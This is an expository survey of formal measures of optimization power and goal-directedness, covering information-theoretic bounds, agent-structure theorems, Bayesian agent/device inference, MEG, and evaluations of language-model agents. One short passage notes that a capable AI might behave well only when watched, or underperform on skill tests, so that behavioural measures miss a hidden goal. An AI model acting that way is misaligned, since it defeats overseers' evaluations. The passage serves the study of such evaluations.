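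The same construction works with a one-bit password. A system that can't see the password gets its message through half the time, for an average of about 500,000 bits, while one that can see it gets a million. The gain grows without limit as the message gets longer, so dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, concludes that a single observed bit can add "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization. Wentworth guessed that each observed bit can roughly double the amount of optimization, but this can't be the whole rule, because in the coin case one observed bit raises it from 0 bits to 1.

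Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds here. Suppose the password protects a million random bits of storage. Entering the right password lets the controller set them all to zero, and a wrong guess leaves them unchanged. A controller that knows the 50-bit password removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind one facing the same lock removes almost none. The theorem permits this difference because ΔH_blind is the most that a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution. If the password were always the same, a blind controller that always entered it would clear the storage. ΔH_blind is therefore a million bits, and the theorem allows the controller that knows the password to remove up to 1,000,050.

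*Proof Explained* shows that the inequality would be false if the blind controller had to start from the actual distribution. Wentworth's comparison keeps the distribution of passwords fixed, which is why he finds such a large gain. The broader baseline makes the theorem true but uninformative in this case. Someone who saw the storage go blank would have excellent reason to think the controller knew the password, but the theorem doesn't imply that it had any information.

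The password resembles the button that produces a perfect world. Most of its power comes from the lock, and dr s asked what the lock uses up. In a world with reversible laws, like those of physics, the lock has to swap bits, because copying a message over existing bits would erase information. Even a lock that compares two bits and swaps two others needs two more bits that someone prepared in advance, and it leaves those two unreliable for the next calculation.

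### From good behaviour to agent structure

Being an agent requires much more than having information about one's surroundings. The agent structure problem is whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Scott Garrabrant wrote about it in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) provisionally describes agent structure as having three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of different actions, and a representation of the agent's values.

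Researchers have made the most progress on the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals. They prove that if the agent is good enough at these goals, its choices alone are enough to recover the probabilities that govern its environment.

Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability P. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times, and to commit beforehand to one of two goals: either the door will open at most k times, or it will open more than k times. We then repeat the question for different values of k. If the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is around 70, its choices imply that P is about 0.7. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

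√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.7 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent, and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent. For agents that pursue only immediate results, the authors prove that no such recovery is possible.

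This theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, never chooses at random, and stays within a fixed failure rate on every goal in the test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three assumptions. The agent may choose at random and needs to do well only on average. If it sees only part of the state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so its choices may not reveal the true probabilities. But its memory must still distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions on the goals in the test. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

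Neither result shows that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only the agent's policy, which is the action it takes for each goal and history. A huge table listing the right action for every case would have the same policy as an agent that searched through plans, so the procedure would recover the same world model from both. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly argues that the original theorem, which people often cite in this context, implies nothing about internal structure on its own.

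Altair's main proposal for excluding such tables is to limit the length of a policy's description. With ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows, while a program that plans might be fairly short. But short programs can also succeed without planning. For example, a program that follows the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops. The policies must therefore also be tested in a wide range of environments.

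Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, how long it has run and how well it has performed. He would find a disproof equally exciting. But he had not defined "amount of agent structure", and he wrote that the idea was not yet even a conjecture. Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". The results of 2025 and 2026 don't define the amount of agent structure either, and they leave open whether a short policy that does well in many environments must contain a planner or a representation of its values.

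## Whether goals can be inferred from behaviour

If competent behaviour doesn't show that a system stores its goals anywhere, an observer has to infer the goals from the behaviour. Every outcome-based score depends on this inference because it needs a preference ordering over outcomes, which the outcomes don't supply. But any outcome is the best possible one under some ordering.

### Goals invented after the fact

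An observer who sees thirty coins land and then claims that their goal was to land in exactly that sequence can credit them with 30 bits, the highest possible score. But any other sequence would have scored the same under a goal invented to match it, so the score is not evidence that the coins had a goal.

Even for a system that responds to its surroundings, we can take any policy and define a utility function that is 1 if the system follows that policy and 0 if it doesn't. Every policy is therefore optimal for some utility function, including a rock's policy of doing nothing.

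Penalizing complicated goals, as Yudkowsky's message-length principle does, makes it harder to claim that coins had the goal of producing whatever sequence came up. Another check is to keep the goal fixed and flip the coins again. If the sequence was a goal, it should come up a second time, but 30 fair flips repeat a given sequence only about once in a billion attempts. Someone could rescue the claim by inventing a longer goal that covers all 60 flips, so repetition helps only if the observer may not change the goal, or is penalized for changing it.

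Changing the conditions between observations helps more. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size, but a plumber who wanted to reduce the flow would look for a bigger one.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of its construction. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between these stances into a calculation.

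A device, in their sense, is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes an action that is best for it. If we start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. This discourages inventing goals after the fact, because a goal that is one of a thousand equally likely candidates contributes only a thousandth of its probability to the average.

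A falling stone is a device on this account, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easy to describe as wanting to win, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. It can therefore count as an agent here whether or not it searches through possible moves.

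Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the triangle's last move and to what is in the cell ahead. There are 24 such contexts and four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. The device model starts by giving each move in a context a probability of 1/4 and updates these probabilities as the triangle moves. If the triangle makes the same move the first three times it is in a context, the probability of that move there rises to 4/7. The agent model has only four goals, one for each balloon, and allows for any rate of mistakes.

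Orseau and colleagues report the results as natural logarithms. Converted to bits, they show how long a description of each path would be under either model, so the shorter description wins:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 29.0 | 65.7 |
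| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The direct path favours an agent by 9.9 bits, or about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence for an agent, because the path is longer and the balloon is hard to reach.

The other rows show how much the result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. The agent that changed its mind is classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to switch along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent model would need 132.9 bits, and the device model would win. The experiment didn't test whether the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, because the agent model didn't include that goal. For the random walker, guessing each move would take 2 bits, or 200 bits for the whole path, and both models needed more than that. The formula still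 gives a 92 per cent probability that the random walker is a device, because it allows only agents and devices.

Agents are even harder to distinguish from devices if the devices include every possible program. Some of these programs work out the best action for a goal, so an observer can also describe any agent as a device, and the description is longer only by the fixed length of the planning program. However long the observer watches, the evidence can't favour the agent model by more than that length allows. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the agent model's planning carries no such penalty, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. They call the final probability subjective, which seems right because the observer chooses the penalties.

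### Kosoy's measure

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who sets out her approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares a policy with other policies instead of with a device. For a policy π and a utility function U, one form of her measure starts from

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random program does at least as well as π by U)

This is optimization power with the policy as the outcome and a random program as the baseline. A program n bits long has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs are more likely. To measure how agent-like the policy is, one finds the utility function U that maximizes g(π | U) − K(U), where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes U.

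A machine that always prints the thirty coin flips scores about zero. A random program has about one chance in 2³⁰ of printing the same sequence, so g is about 30 bits, and subtracting the 30 or so bits it takes to state the goal leaves about zero. A machine that always prints ones also scores close to zero, because its goal is simple but very short programs achieve it too. A policy would score about 800 bits if its goal took 200 bits to state and only programs of at least 1,000 bits did as well at it.

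*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also penalizes the beliefs one has to attribute to the system, since strange beliefs can justify any behaviour as easily as strange desires can. A policy's score can't exceed the length of its shortest description by more than a constant, so Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in that description that contribute to agency. Changing the programming language used to measure description length also shifts the score by at most a constant.

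Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't justify attributing a utility function, because one can always attribute the function that rewards exactly the observed policy. Kosoy answers that this function is about as complicated as the policy, so it scores about zero. This seems to rule out the contrived goals, but it doesn't show that only one goal is left, and Kosoy says that a rock has no canonical utility function. She hoped to prove that the goals of an ideal agent are essentially unique. The conjecture is false as she stated it, though other versions might be true.

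Computing time is a problem here too, because the formula above ignores it. A short program that examines every continuation of a chess game would play perfectly if it could run for long enough, so even an excellent chess program scores very low. Kosoy has proposed versions that also penalize programs for the time and memory they use, and such a penalty seems necessary for any system that works within a real computer's limits. Even the version without this penalty cannot be calculated exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every function.

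### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's goal-directedness towards a given utility function as how much better we can predict its decisions by assuming it pursues that function than by guessing at random. The paper calls this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The calculation needs a prediction of what a system pursuing the utility function U would do. Predicting perfect choices would exclude every system that makes mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for all levels of competence. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, since this assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does by U. MEG then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour:

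MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The maximum is over the policies π\* just described, and the sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, s is the information it has, and n is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be at the left or the right end, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision like this, the most random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where a higher β means more reliable choices. The chance of going towards the cheese is therefore

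e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2, or about 0.69. Predictions from this policy have an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guesses. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

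They prove three main properties of MEG. First, adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by any nonzero number leaves MEG unchanged. Fixing β at 1 would break this property, since doubling the utilities would make the perfect mouse look more goal-directed. Second, MEG is at least zero and at most the sum of log n over all the decisions. Third, it is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect.

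One can read the score as the average amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten independent trials with the 80 per cent mouse would give about 2.8 bits of evidence, or odds of about 7 to 1. An observer who doesn't know the utility function can calculate MEG for each function in a class and take the highest value.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than it intended. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff squares −10 and all others −1. In one experiment, they gradually raised the share of the agent's actions that were random from 10 to 90 per cent. MEG fell towards zero, both for the real reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a small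 neural network could represent.

In another experiment, they widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the MEG of optimal policies for each version. MEG for the real reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies would have done well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

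### Several goals, one behaviour

The wider goals in CliffWorld show how such a measure can pick the wrong goal. The policies were optimal for a reward that treated all the goal squares alike, but a narrower goal explained their behaviour better. Using the narrower goal to predict what the agent would do if the nearest squares became unreachable would give the wrong answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this problem is general. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. Changing the conditions, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, can separate some of these goals, but each test leaves finer distinctions unresolved, and one can't list them all in advance. They conclude that goal-directedness can't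 be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems too pessimistic where people have agreed on the model and the range of goals, since they can then get the same answer and test its predictions. But their argument is a fair warning against treating the best-fitting goal as the one the system really has.

Intermediate goals add to the ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. For example, if a person's work affects their retirement only through their savings, the work will look at least as strongly aimed at saving as at retiring. An observer can therefore detect that there is a goal without waiting for the final outcome. But people with different plans for retirement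 could save in the same way.

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do next, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to get good outcomes for as many patients as possible. The AI knows that A works for 40 per cent of ordinary patients and B for 60 per cent. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

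Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. In one, A would work for 20 per cent of the new patients and B for 80 per cent. In the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The AI might have learned either, so its past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in the new conditions, assuming that the AI always takes the option it believes is best and is right about the effects of its choices in the old conditions. Roughly speaking, ruling out a choice is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old data. In the lever experiment of Richens and colleagues, the experimenter could recover an agent's beliefs by setting the agent many different goals, which someone who only watches can't do.

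### Choosing what to measure

The results also depend on which variables the observer includes. If utility functions may refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. The machine that always prints the same thirty coin flips would score 30 bits. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the agent's position on the grid. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. But if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

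*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether something is an agent at all depends on arbitrary choices by the observer. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and in some cases a system counts as an agent under one plausible choice of causal variables but not under another. As with choosing a baseline, the answer depends on the choice, but an observer who states the choice can still be right or wrong about what follows from it.

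Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples test whether goals can be inferred from behaviour. In the first, there is no cheese in the maze, so a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, which seems correct for a measure of evidence, though the mouse may still want cheese. In the second, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends on whether the analyst counts different routes into the black hole as different outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for the same cheese, where each has to guess what the other will do. Methods exist for such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

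Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether one can consistently interpret a system's changing internal states as beliefs about hidden facts, and its actions as optimal given those beliefs and a goal. Their test doesn't compare predictions. It requires knowing the internal states, so it isn't purely behavioural, and it is strict because the actions must be optimal.

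### What capable systems reveal

A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these causes by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks, and tests of its separate skills suggest it could reach a height of 10. If random building reaches 2 and the model reaches 6, it scores one half. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow.

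If a model also held back on the tests of its separate skills, the method would underestimate its abilities and make it look more goal-directed than it was.

A capable system might also behave well because it knows someone is watching, or because good behaviour temporarily serves another goal. None of the measures in this section would detect a hidden goal if the system acted as an honest one would in every situation the observer tried. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, not as evidence that there are none.

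This is one reason Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and also examined its internal activity. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

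With the door removed but the key left in the grid, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model took the key 67 per cent of the time. These moves alone could mean either that the model has a slight desire for keys or that it wants only the goal square and wrongly expects to need the key.

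Arghal and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look wrong on the real grid may be reasonable given the map. However, the researchers had told the model which square to reach, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method could find a goal nobody had given the model.

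## Whether the bits form a consistent measure

If we know the goal, as the researchers did in the grid experiment, we know the preference ordering. But a score in bits also depends on the baseline, and reasonable baselines can give very different scores for the same result.

### One tidy room, six scores

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagines a robot that tidies a room. The participant gives the room one chance in 2,048 of ending up tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room.

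To compare this with other baselines, suppose the room contains five toys. Each toy could be in any of eight places, only one of which is right. The robot has four buttons, one of which starts its tidying routine. A child who lives in the house sometimes tidies too.

| Baseline | Chance of a tidy room | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement of the toys is equally likely | 1 in 32,768 | 15 |
| "Tidy" and "untidy" are equally likely | 1 in 2 | 1 |
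| The robot stays switched off | 1 in 2,048 | 11 |
| Someone presses one of the four buttons at random | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| A parent expects the child to tidy up anyway | 3 in 4 | 0.42 |
| A parent knows that the robot will run and usually works | 99 in 100 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show that counting states gives a result that depends on how finely the analyst describes the room, even though it looks like the most objective method. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong discussed a similar problem, using an agent whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can. The agent prints 0. If the printer is limited to ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ numbers and scores 33 bits. If the limit is twenty digits, the same output scores 66 bits, although printing 0 is no harder.

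Counting outcomes can also give credit for something that was going to happen anyway. Another participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If the lawful outcome ranks highest and every outcome counts equally, anything gets an enormous score simply because the laws of physics hold.

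The random-button baseline measures how well a system uses the options it has. A reader of Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) recommended random action as the baseline so that a paralysed person would not score lower just for being unable to raise an arm. Altair objected that forest fires and natural selection have no obvious set of outputs to randomize. He added that random outputs can do far more harm than no output, since a car will hit things if someone fiddles blindly with its controls but not if it stays parked. The reader replied that driving with no intelligence would be exactly like that blind fiddling.

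The two baselines seem to measure different things. Random control is the right baseline for judging the driver's skill, and a parked car is the right one for judging what difference the driving made. The same distinction applies to Armstrong's remark that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. The king may well score higher than the peasant when the baseline is an empty throne, because people carry out his orders, but he might score almost nothing when the baseline is random orders from the same throne.

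With inaction, the difficulty is deciding what to leave out. We can leave a robot in a cupboard, but Altair couldn't say what it would mean for an optimizing process in general to be absent. Its matter might be missing or inactive, or the process might never have existed. Armstrong pointed out that a world with the optimizer is never exactly the same as a world without it. We have to decide which differences to ignore before we can say how likely "the same" outcome would have been.

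People often use their own abilities as a baseline without noticing. Suppose a chess move is the best of 32 legal moves, and so scores 5 bits against random play. If nine human players in ten would find it, it scores only 0.15 bits against them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested that many people in 2008 thought machines weren't intelligent at all partly because they were comparing the machines' solutions with ones that any human would find obvious.

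### Taking the agent out of the picture

Abram Demski has raised a deeper objection to the baseline. The baseline for the drive to the airport is a driver who turns at random, but the visitor expects to arrive whichever turns the friend takes. Arriving is nearly certain under the visitor's own beliefs, so it scores about zero bits.

To get the random driver, the visitor has to forget that the friend is heading somewhere but remember everything else, such as the layout of the streets. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would have to include a way of detecting agents, to determine what to forget. If so, we can use the score to confirm that a suspected agent is one, but not to find agents in the first place.

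A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a related worry that nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything, because nothing would surprise them. One reply was that the measure is meant to be relative to a prior. It describes how surprising a result would be to someone who believed there was no optimizer, whether or not anyone believes that. Learning how the robot works doesn't change its 11 bits, because they depend only on what would happen without it. Another reply offered a controlled experiment for anyone uneasy about imagined worlds, in which someone puts the robot in a messy room and records the result, then recreates the same mess and records what happens without the robot.

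This answers the worry about knowing too much, but not Demski's objection, because the experimenter must already know that the robot is the thing to remove. Another difficulty is that someone who knew exactly what would happen without the robot would give a tidy room a probability of either 0 or 1, so the robot would score either infinitely many bits or none. A score in between requires some ignorance about the room or some variation between repeated experiments.

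### When the better action gets the lower score

When an action has several possible results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by averaging the bits of those results, weighted by their probabilities. The worse of two actions can get the higher score.

Suppose the baseline makes three outcomes equally likely, and their utilities are 0, 3 and 4. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits and has a utility of 3. A fair gamble between the worst and best outcomes scores 0.79 bits on average, but its expected utility is only 2.

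Subtracting the score for doing nothing doesn't help. Doing nothing leaves all three outcomes equally likely, so it has an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. Relative to this baseline, guaranteeing the middle outcome raises expected utility but lowers the average score by 0.14 bits, while the gamble lowers expected utility but raises the average score by 0.07 bits.

Armstrong had found the same conflict in 2012. In his example there are eight equally likely states, and a system has an even chance of reaching the best or the fourth best. These score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the average is 2 bits, the same as reaching the second-best state for certain. If the best state is worth ten trillion and none of the others is worth more than 6, the gamble is much better than the second-best state. If the second-best state is instead worth only slightly less than ten trillion, the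 gamble is much worse. The states are ranked the same way in both cases, so the scores in bits are the same too.

Armstrong also tried counting every gamble as a separate outcome. There are infinitely many gambles, and no other gamble is as good as getting the best state for certain, so the baseline probability of doing that well is zero and the certain best state scores infinitely many bits. If we still score a gamble by averaging the scores of its possible results, a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the best state, and otherwise the worst, also scores infinitely many bits.

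Another attempted repair scores an action by how likely the baseline is to give a result at least as good as the action's expected utility. If utilities under the baseline follow a normal distribution, an action that raises expected utility by one standard deviation scores about 2.65 bits. But in the three-outcome example, the guaranteed outcome and the gamble both score 0.58 bits, although their expected utilities are 3 and 2 respectively, because only the middle and best outcomes are good enough to count in either case.

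*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a measure that uses the utilities more directly. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from each outcome's utility, then scores the actual outcome by the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. In the example, all of the expected utility comes from the top two outcomes, so the middle outcome scores 0 bits. The best outcome contributes 4/7 of it and scores 0.81 bits. The gamble therefore still scores higher, at 0.40 bits to 0.

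This version also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. The formula approaches Yudkowsky's original count, contrary to the essay's claim that such an addition can make the score as low as one likes.

### What the conditions leave

In a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, also from 2023, Matt MacDermott and colleagues asked whether any measure could avoid all these problems. They looked for a score that depends on the baseline, on the probabilities that an action gives to the outcomes, and on a utility function. They wanted it to meet these conditions:

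- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
- Invariance: adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the score unchanged.
- Zero for no change: an action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
- Linearity: if chance decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

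They also wanted the measure to be interesting, in the sense of offering insights that are hard to get from the utilities themselves. But they proved that a score which meets the formal conditions must have the form

score = k × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline)

where k is a positive number that can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action.

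The proof starts from linearity. Every gamble is a mixture of outcomes that are certain, so an action's score must be the average of numbers attached to its outcomes. Monotonicity then requires these numbers to rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. Two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, as with the two scales for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. The numbers must be the utilities multiplied by some positive k, plus a constant. The condition that no change scores zero fixes the constant. Invariance requires k to halve when the utilities double, and continuity stops k from jumping.

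The conditions contradict each other unless we exclude the case where all outcomes have the same utility. As we shrink the utilities towards zero, invariance keeps the score fixed. But once they reach zero, every action has the same expected utility as the baseline, so the score has to drop to zero.

There are several reasonable choices of k. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst utilities gives the guaranteed middle outcome a score of 0.17 and the gamble −0.08, but this gap, too, changes if we add a terrible outcome that can't happen. A reader suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which impossible outcomes don't affect. This gives scores of 0.39 and −0.20, but it fails if the baseline outcome is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero. Whichever k we choose, the score ranks actions in the same order as expected utility.

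MacDermott and colleagues take the result as moderately strong evidence that any interesting measure must give up one of the other conditions, though they allow that a subtler choice of k might be interesting. Yudkowsky's count satisfies invariance and linearity but fails the other three conditions. For example, it fails continuity when the worst of the three outcomes gradually improves from 0 to 3. The middle outcome scores 0.58 bits until the two tie, and then its score drops to 0.

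Another reader questioned whether monotonicity and zero for no change were reasonable conditions. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. Even if the job pays more, it isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization power. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and a difficult robbery that brings in little money isn't very useful. The conditions therefore suit a measure of how much good an action does by the agent's own standards better than a measure of how difficult a result was to bring about.

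### What other measures give up

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) was an early request for a fully defined, agreed measure. One reply said Yudkowsky's count had little practical use. Every alternative proposed since then involves a trade-off.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up linearity. It starts with the size of the disturbance that an action causes, meaning how far it shifts the probabilities of outcomes, for better or worse. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

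D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

where p is the baseline and q is the new distribution. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline level.

In the three-outcome example, the smallest change to the probabilities that gives an expected utility of 3 sets them to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst outcome to best. This is a change of 0.14 bits, so guaranteeing the middle outcome scores 0.14 bits. The guarantee changes the probabilities far more than that, but the excess counts as wasted motion. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so Garrabrant's measure ranks the two actions correctly.

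However, the formula handles certainty poorly. Suppose there are only two outcomes, good and bad, and the baseline makes them equally likely. The table shows the score in bits for actions that make the good outcome increasingly probable, and the score with p and q swapped in the formula.

| Chance of the good outcome | Garrabrant's measure | With p and q swapped | Yudkowsky's count |
|---|---|---|---|
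| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Guaranteeing the good outcome gives the bad one a probability of zero, and the formula divides by that zero, so the score is infinite. Turning a coin to heads would score as much as guaranteeing an outcome that had one chance in a trillion. Infinite scores don't break any of the conditions, but they make the measure unhelpful for comparing perfectly reliable systems. Swapping p and q gives the guarantee of heads 1 bit, which matches Yudkowsky's count. But the swapped version is infinite whenever an action brings about something that the baseline had ruled out.

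Linearity also fails in the two-outcome case. If a coin toss decides between doing nothing and guaranteeing the good outcome, the good outcome has a probability of 0.75. Garrabrant's measure gives this 0.21 bits, but doing nothing scores zero and guaranteeing the good outcome scores infinity, so the average of the two scores is infinite. Without linearity, an action's score isn't an average over its possible outcomes, so we can't say how many bits each outcome contributed.

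John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utilities to bits in another way. He gives each outcome a probability that rises exponentially with its utility, then designs a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter names. Using powers of 2, utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, and names of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The guaranteed middle outcome takes 1.64 bits to describe, while the even gamble between the other two takes 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference matches the guarantee's advantage of one unit of expected utility.

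That match is exact for any pair of actions, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the method adds nothing to expected utility as a measure. The method also isn't invariant to the scale of the utilities. Multiplying them by ten leaves the preferences unchanged, but a guarantee that was better by one bit becomes better by ten. Wentworth himself notes that each utility function has a family of codes, one for every choice of scale. Some participants in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that real systems might have a natural scale, set by the smallest difference the system will optimize for, but nobody could say how to find it.

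One of Wentworth's readers objected that shrinking the set of possibilities has little to do with how much anyone gains. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone hates a quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Moving to the part they like shrinks the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however terrible the other quarter is. Wentworth replied that this is a strength, because such a person is easy to satisfy. The reader then imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the top row takes more work than filling the bottom row, but each result is one of about 17 trillion arrangements, so both score 44 bits. Wentworth answered that energy matters because we could use it to achieve other things, so the extra energy would show up if we counted the rest of the world. That seems right, but it means the number of bits in one part of the world doesn't show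 how much effort a result took.

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair used the rate at which expected utility grows in proportion to its current size:

optimization power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

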